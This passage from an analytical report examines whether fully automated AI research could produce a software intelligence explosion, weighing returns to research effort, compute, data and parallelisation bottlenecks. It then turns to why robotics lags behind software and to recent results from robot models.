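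Compute is a larger problem. If AI takes over the research while compute stays fixed, labour multiplies but the capacity to run experiments does not. In a common economic model, with compute weighted at two-thirds, doubling labour alone raises total research input by only 26%. The r that matters after automation is then a third of the measured one, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. How far labour can substitute for compute is disputed, and the historical data do not settle it.

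They also doubt that the equation holds so far outside the data. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply effort by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that suddenly adding enough AI researchers would produce almost unlimited progress in five minutes, before a single experiment had finished.

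That is why Ho and Whitfill want experiments. Research managers could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many useful ideas each team finds. Researchers could retrain models with old and new data to learn how much of the progress credited to better algorithms came from better data, and test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill consider experiments the most promising way to learn more but do not expect them to settle everything, because testing an idea at the scale of the leading models requires compute that only a few companies have.

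### A threshold for partial automation

Estimates of r describe what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate itself earlier, while people still do much of the research. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in staff, training compute or any other outside input.

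In their model, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises in response to research effort, which is r
- how much research effort rises in response to more capable AI
- how much AI capability rises in response to software efficiency

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration fades unless people keep adding inputs.

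They set the first quantity, r, to 1 because software efficiency, staff and experimental compute had all been roughly tripling each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past models imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With r at 1, the loop keeps going only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

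Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close Anthropic was to the threshold by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and they take at face value the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. That gain is about 9% per point, compounded. At the threshold rate of 15% per point, research would have become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

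The true figure for this period was probably lower than 9%, because the staff were estimating their own productivity and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

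The threshold also depends on the model's assumptions. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, instead of the assumed 1, the requirement falls from 15% a point to about 8%, and the reported 9% would already exceed it. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate in the paper suggests, the effect would be similar. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. The finding that AI companies have not crossed it therefore depends about as much on the value of r as on how useful agents are. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose". It identifies the link from capability to the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

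A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model requires two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that one by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by just under half. Progress speeds up briefly, then slows until the other computation improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because some work is much easier to check than the rest. An agent can measure at once whether a program runs faster, but learning whether a new network design works better may take a long training run.

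The same unevenness could keep an acceleration narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. These might improve quickly in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, while AI improves much more slowly at other useful work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would matter less for robotics, unless the systems discovered something general, such as a way for AI to learn new skills from very little data.

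### How big the explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that full automation has arrived and estimates how much progress would follow. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months or less are about 40% and 10%.

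Here, a year of progress means a year at the 2020–2024 pace, when both hardware and software were improving. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so making three years of progress in one year with hardware fixed requires six years' worth of software improvements. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

The starting point is a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. The company never stops to let people understand the results or check that they are safe. Forethought then runs the growth equation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

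| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort (r), at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought estimates that 900 times the labour would make progress only eight times as fast, mostly because compute is fixed and researchers get in one another's way. In its simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 2.8, for a total of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the survey asked the question. Forethought chose 8 partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of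 the easy improvements.

The room for improvement is the most speculative input. Forethought guesses that training the first fully automated researcher will take about ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up and learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a large improvement, and the brain is far from ideal. It sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research, and can change its connections only locally. Multiplying such guesses gives a further improvement of between ten thousand and ten billion times. As software approaches the limit, the model lowers r step by step to zero, so every simulated explosion eventually slows and stops.

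Of the four inputs, r affects the result most, because its effect compounds. Doubling the initial speed-up only makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, and the full range of initial speed-ups covers a factor of 16. With the other inputs at their medians, each doubling of software initially takes 14% less time than the one before if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4. If those rates held for ten doublings, or about two and a half years' worth of software progress at the old pace, the two cases would differ in speed by a factor of about 100.

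Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software to improve at 60 times its old pace. The largest initial speed-up in the model is 32 times, so the forecast's 10% chance of this comes only from runs where r is high enough to keep progress accelerating. The distance to the limit matters most for the largest outcomes. Forethought gives a 40% chance that the limit is less than ten years of progress away, in which case no value of r can produce ten years.

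Forethought reached its median r of 1.2 by adjusting an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled the estimate to 2.8 because efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then cut the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because some discoveries become possible only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Forethought describes its inputs as partly guesswork, and each adjustment could reasonably be much larger or smaller.

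Forethought and Ho and Whitfill disagree most about how much to reduce r to account for fixed compute. Forethought reduces it by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's model reduces it by two-thirds. With the larger reduction and Forethought's other adjustments unchanged, r would be about 0.5, and software progress would slow down from the first doubling after automation.

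## Limits from computing power, data and training time

How much fixed compute lowers r depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training models with it. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and run each one with less compute, but sceptics expect those savings to run out. Progress would then slow, because the number of experiments would stay fixed while new ideas kept getting harder to find. AI systems that do research also run on compute, so a company that runs more of them has fewer chips left for experiments.

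### How far labour can replace compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, states the objection with a formula that economists use for production from labour and machines:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour, and Y is the research input they produce together. Davidson equates Y with the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the work depends on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1−ρ).

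If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to K^α · L^(1−α). Ho and Whitfill used this case when they cut r by two-thirds. Fixed compute weakens the effect of extra labour there, but enough labour can still raise the pace to any level. If ρ is below 0, fixed compute sets a ceiling. With K = 1, equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 · L^−0.2)^−5

As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^−5 = 32. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 32. The table gives Y for several values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

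| Labour, relative to the start | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | Unlimited |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling below 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

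Progress would stop accelerating well before it reached the ceiling, because each extra 1% of labour adds less to Y as labour outgrows compute. Putting the formula into the growth equation, with equal weights, shows that progress accelerates only while

r > 1 + L^(−ρ)

where r is the returns to research effort when labour and compute grow together. At ρ = −0.2, r must be above 2 at the start, above 3.5 once labour has grown 100-fold, and above 5 once it has grown 1,000-fold. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, at most 1.9, never meet this condition. Forethought's forecast used an r of 4 before it made any allowance for fixed hardware. That figure meets the condition only until labour has grown 243-fold, and the forecast starts with 900 times as much labour. If the formula held with these values, software progress would jump at full automation and then slow down.

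### Reasons to doubt the formula

Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Nobody has tested the formula on anything like a thousandfold rise in labour, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. The data also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would involve smarter and faster workers too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers considered a company whose researchers all became as good as its best one. Their median guess was that it would progress six times as fast as with researchers of median ability.

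Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0 when economists look at longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. An AI company with a sudden surplus of researchers might therefore gain little until it had reorganised its work around them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise the work in days or weeks. Labour can in principle replace compute entirely, since enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But this wouldn't help a company with a fixed number of chips, because the researchers run on those chips and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than an ordinary program.

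Davidson gives more weight to what the ceilings imply. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early, tune every layer of the software and look for entirely new approaches. A washing-machine factory offers few comparable savings. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a lower ceiling.

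The formula also assumes that no amount of ingenuity can make up for a lack of compute, but AI might improve in several ways, such as through better scaffolding or training data. If even one of these needs few large experiments, AI researchers can concentrate on it.

Forethought concludes that compute probably would not limit an explosion until its later stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early on. The table only partly supports this, since when labour has grown a thousandfold, the pace is 10 times the original at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will increase effective training compute (the hardware used in training multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

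### Evidence from four AI companies

Davidson's other reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Research labour and the number of experiments then both grow during a software explosion, and the argument from fixed compute fails. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

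Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred σ from how each company changed its mix of staff and compute as prices changed:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/c)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

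This version gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its leading models. It gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more frontier experiments.

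The answers differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. When two inputs are complements, a company cannot do without either, so it has to spend a growing share of its budget on whichever becomes relatively more expensive. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, yet the companies spent a smaller share on staff, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Measured by the price of experiments, the companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if the two were complements.

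The choice between the two versions largely determines whether an explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if each software improvement makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

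The data are too weak to settle the choice. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This means the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the frontier regression, as a control and as part of the quantity to be explained, so the close fit is little evidence that this version is right. However, Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute changed the simpler version's estimate, which should not have happened if that version were right.

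Davidson uses recent history to argue against the frontier version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress did not slow down. Better extrapolation from small experiments may explain this. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how small an experiment can be and still predict what happens at full size. If AI researchers keep improving that factor, they can run more informative experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but say it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

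### Improvements that need scale

Apart from its role in testing ideas, compute could also limit software progress because some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. For the same performance, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 operations. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the saving would be more than 20,000-fold.

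Most of that saving comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. A developer who adopted both and then invented nothing more would still appear to make rapid software progress by training larger models. Estimates of r count this progress as a result of research effort, but it comes from growth in hardware and would stop if hardware were fixed.

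If half of measured software progress came from growth in training compute, then with fixed hardware each doubling of research effort would produce half as many doublings of software efficiency, so the returns to research effort, r, would halve. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.6 to 0.95, all too low for an explosion. Davidson, who is otherwise optimistic about such limits, wrote in September 2026 that this limit could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. However, halving Forethought's median of 1.2 would partly double-count this effect, because that figure already includes a cut for discoveries that depend on larger hardware.

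The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments behind the 20,000-fold figure used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure relies on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Scale also doesn't explain why models improved so much in a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little. And software progress may be faster than the threefold a year used in many older estimates of r. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Using tenfold roughly doubles r, which would cancel out the halving.

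Epoch AI's newsletter gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar outcome, so the two disagree more about which obstacle matters most than about the probability.

### Training data beyond human work

Much of what researchers measure as software progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Training on data from a stronger source can save a lot of compute. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. AI companies have been able to use human experts as a stronger source, but AI systems that surpass those experts will have nobody better to imitate.

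Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, argues that data bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. The quantity of data matters least in this argument, because software progress partly consists of learning the same abilities from less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments. AI companies can also watch their systems do AI research, see where they go wrong, and build training tasks to correct the weaknesses.

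Data quality is a more serious problem. AI companies currently improve their data by filtering out poor text, paying specialists to demonstrate their work, and turning existing software into practice tasks. These methods all rely on human skill. Once AI is better than the best human examples, it has to make better ones itself, often by reasoning at length about each one, which uses scarce compute. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it.

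Davidson also predicts a "paradigm tax". When AI first matches human researchers, it will probably still need far more examples than a person to learn a new skill. It will make up for this with its speed, its many copies and the enormous amount people have written about current methods. If it then invents a replacement for the Transformer, it will have no comparable collection of tutorials, discussions and code to learn from. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because today's models learned about Transformers from millions of varied examples. The AI researchers might therefore be worse at using their own inventions than at using existing methods. They could overcome this by generating many examples or finding ways to learn from fewer, but both take effort that could have gone into other research.

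Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. The problems may matter more before an explosion begins. AI companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose their projects. If skills learned on one kind of task transfer poorly to others, companies may have to build training material for most of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues add that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

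### Whether every stage slows down equally

Davidson's claim that progress would still accelerate depends on the loss of human data slowing every stage by about the same proportion. If each stage takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, making every stage 50% longer does not change that ratio. In the growth equation, a constant slowdown lowers δ, the productivity of each researcher, but does not change λ or β, so r stays the same.

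However, progress would slow when the handicap first appeared. For example, if the first two stages take 10 and 8.4 weeks and AI then runs out of better human data, the third stage would take 10.6 weeks instead of 7.1, and the next two would take 8.9 and 7.5. Progress would accelerate again after the third stage, but an observer at that stage might wrongly conclude that the explosion was over.

A handicap that keeps growing is a greater threat. If it grows by a factor h at each stage, the ratio between one stage and the next becomes 0.84h, and acceleration ends once h exceeds 1.19. The margin depends on how strongly progress would accelerate without the handicap. With the average values that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, so the handicap could grow by about 31% per doubling without ending the acceleration.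 With the median inputs of Forethought's 2025 forecast, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so growth of 3.5% per doubling would end it.

The handicap may grow because each new method takes AI research further from what people have written about, which makes the human part of the training data less useful. Forethought notes that AI-generated data alone often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data. Checking may also become harder as the work becomes longer and more complicated. But the handicap could also shrink, because the paradigm tax disappears once AI can learn a new method from a few good explanations. Davidson expects AI to reach that point late in an explosion.

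The historical record helps only a little, because nearly all of it comes from a time when companies could still improve their data by drawing on human skill. Davidson points out that data in some fields are already close to the level of the best human work. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the initial handicap is probably small. But the handicap could still grow later, and where r is only slightly above 1, as in Forethought's median case, even slow growth in the handicap could end the acceleration.

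### Work that has to happen in order

The generation time depends partly on how long training runs take. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around long runs by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, but they found no direct evidence of how much time-consuming steps would limit progress. Adding chips does not solve the problem by itself, because many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company could do more runs at once, but it could not make each run as short as it might like.

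Human and AI researchers also have to wait for one another's results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to cut a robot factory's production costs. The factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, however many of today's engineers join the project, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

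The standard growth equation has no such limit, as Ho and Whitfill also pointed out. Trammell therefore limits useful research input to the available research labour, L, or the amount that current tools can put to use at once, P, whichever is smaller. When P is smaller than L, P^λ replaces L^λ in the growth equation.

With the earlier example's values of λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in software gives a company a hundred times as much AI labour. What happens next depends on how much P has grown:

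- If P has grown at least a hundredfold, the standard result holds.
- If P has grown less than that but more than about 22-fold, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If P has grown about 22-fold, it only just offsets the rising difficulty of the problems, and growth is exponential.

Measurements of r cannot distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress, so the historical record reveals little about how quickly P can grow. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and full automation could increase that number enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

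AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large but finite one-time rise in P. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

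*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights come in sequence and extra copies do not produce them sooner. It argues that AI can divide up routine engineering, but that a new network design or training method requires finishing a single line of thought. Faster thinking still helps, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thought in less than four days. But it does not shorten an experiment that the next thought depends on. If a researcher needs ten experiments in a row and each takes a week, the project takes at least ten weeks.

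Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers forecasts of its timing incomplete without an estimate of P. One proposed test is to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents could work on the problem before they began to duplicate one another's work, and by how much better coordination tools raised that number.

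### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that AI cannot do could also hold up research, as in Tadepalli's model. As AI cuts the time and cost of the other tasks, the remaining ones take up a growing share of both, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect.

The formula for labour and compute can be used to estimate this limit, with K now standing for human work and α for the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still do 5% of the tasks and ρ is −1, unlimited AI labour raises output at most 20-fold. If their share falls to 1%, the maximum is 100-fold. At ρ = −0.2, a 5% share allows a rise of more than three-million-fold. A small set of tasks that are hard to automate can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how well other work can substitute for them. Chan and colleagues know of no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they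 would hold back progress.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Its model also does not assume that hardware is fixed. In the model, progress or automation in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

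The links between fields matter because two fields could sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. In a simplified case, AI does all the research on software and chips, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. Progress then accelerates if the r for software and the r for hardware add up to more than 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the two fields together could drive an AI-technology explosion.

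In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields led to a mathematical singularity within six years. Real progress can't become infinite, so it would have to fall behind the simulated path before then.

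## Why robots lag behind software, and how far they have come

The argument that robotics comes next assumes that machines will take over physical work later than computer work. By late 2026 that order was clear. Nearly all the visible progress in AI was in knowledge work, as *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out, and the public could try ChatGPT but no general-purpose robot. How long the lag will last is harder to judge, because some of its causes weakened quickly in 2025 and 2026 while others barely changed.

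### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation is Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people do without thinking can be harder to automate than tasks they find difficult. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but that giving it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around was extremely hard or impossible.

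Moravec's explanation comes from evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do it well. People are unaware of the work these parts do, so they underestimate it. Abstract thought is much newer, less than 100,000 years old by Moravec's guess, and people are not especially good at it. A machine therefore has a lower human standard to meet in reasoning than in picking up a cup.

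The pattern still holds for many ordinary skills. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two leading developers of humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people) whether their companies' machines could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved.

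But how long ago a physical skill evolved is a poor guide to how early machines acquired it. Running is ancient, yet in August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Vision is ancient too, and computers have been good at recognising objects in photographs for years. Skilled use of the hands evolved much more recently, and robots are worse at it. CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) treats plugging in a cable as a more revealing test than running, because the robot has to see the socket, line up the plug and push with the right force.

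Researchers could also get enormous amounts of practice material for both running and image recognition, using simulated robots for the first and labelled photographs for the second. But there are few usable records of hands at work, and simulators model hands poorly. The paradox may explain part of this shortage, since people rarely write down how they do things unconsciously. If practice material matters most, the difficult skills could become much easier once somebody collects it.

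### The data gap

In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the material used to train a large model of text and images (Goldberg, 2025, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*). The largest comparable collection of robot data came to about one year.

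Text is plentiful because people wrote it for other reasons, but robot data mostly has to be created for training, because it must pair video with the motor commands that produced each movement. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. Cameras film the scene and a computer records the position of every joint while the person repeats the task many times. Goldberg noted that at the 2025 rate of collection, it would take 100,000 years to gather as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

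A simulator can produce video and motor commands together, as fast as the computers allow. This works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for handling objects, which depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how far soft materials give and how friction changes. A robot that misjudges a contact by a fraction of a millimetre may drop a glass. Video of people is another possible source of training data, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. But a flat image doesn't show precisely how the fingers moved in three dimensions, and Goldberg does not expect researchers to solve that problem in the foreseeable future.

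Goldberg would rather have robots record data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes package-sorting machines that gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year collection behind the 100,000-year estimate, but it all comes from handling packages, and a general-purpose robot needs varied data as well as a large amount. Goldberg therefore proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same. Engineers would combine machine learning with conventional methods to make the robots reliable enough to sell, then use the data to move into related jobs, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them.

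*Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still described a massive shortage of robot training data in January 2026. Three months later, the robotics company Generalist announced a way around part of it. Its *GEN-1* describes a robot model trained first on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices as they did millions of activities. Generalist trained the model on more than half a million hours of these recordings, or about 57 years, before using any data from robots. It then added about an hour of robot data for each task it tested.

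If those hours counted in full, the gap would have shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold in eight months, and eleven more doublings of the data would close it. They probably should not count in full, because a person's hand differs from a robot's gripper, and Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that recordings of people lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force. The target may also be too high, since much of the text on the internet has nothing to do with moving objects, and nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot requires. Goldberg's figure shows how little robot data existed in 2025, but it is a poor basis for predicting when the gap will close.

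Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, is also collecting recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a large and varied collection. It also reports that Figure's robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from first-person human video, with no robot data for that skill. This is a fairly easy case of learning from video, because navigation needs less precision than finger work.

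### What the newest robot models can do

A robot model is a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced the vision-language-action model, a version that builds on the technology behind chatbots. If someone tells a robot "I'm thirsty", the model can produce the steps for finding a drink and picking it up. Engineers previously had to program those steps by hand.

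The results of four recent models depend heavily on how much preparation each had for the test. Generalist chose the tasks for GEN-1 and prepared the model for them. Its next model, announced in August 2026 in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, attempted ten short tasks such as opening jars and zips. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* includes a test with objects that were new to the robot. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

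| Model | Test | Preparation for the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | New objects | None | 15% |
| GR00T N1.5 | New objects | Videos of people handling such objects | 55% |
| Helix 2.5 | Whole chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | None in those homes | 56% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks | One demonstration, 3–12 seconds long | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks | Five minutes of demonstrations per task | 83% |
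| GEN-1 | Selected tasks, such as folding boxes | About an hour of robot data per task | 99% |

The companies ran these tests themselves, and the tasks differ too much for readers to rank the models by comparing rows. For example, making a bed in a stranger's house is much harder than unzipping a pouch.

GEN-1's 99% success rate is close to what some businesses need. Generalist's previous model, five months older, averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a version without the wearable recordings averaged 19%. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as before. At that speed, a 99% success rate means about three failures an hour, so somebody has to be nearby. Generalist filmed the robot folding 200 boxes in a row without help. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would do this in about 13% of attempts, so either its true rate on boxes was higher or the company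 filmed one of its better runs. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%.

Robots also struggle in new surroundings. In Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, calls limited generalisation the biggest bottleneck for humanoids. Wang said that a model with enough data can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but can do much worse when the object or the room changes. Figure's 56% fits that description. If a robot succeeds at each chore 56% of the time, independently of the others, and is asked to tidy the living room, fold the towels and make the bed, it will finish all three only about 18% of the time.

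Figure also tested a model trained without its recordings of human behaviour, and that model finished only 9% of the trials. Adding the recordings raised success sixfold, which is good evidence that a lack of data was holding the robots back. NVIDIA's results with new objects also support this.

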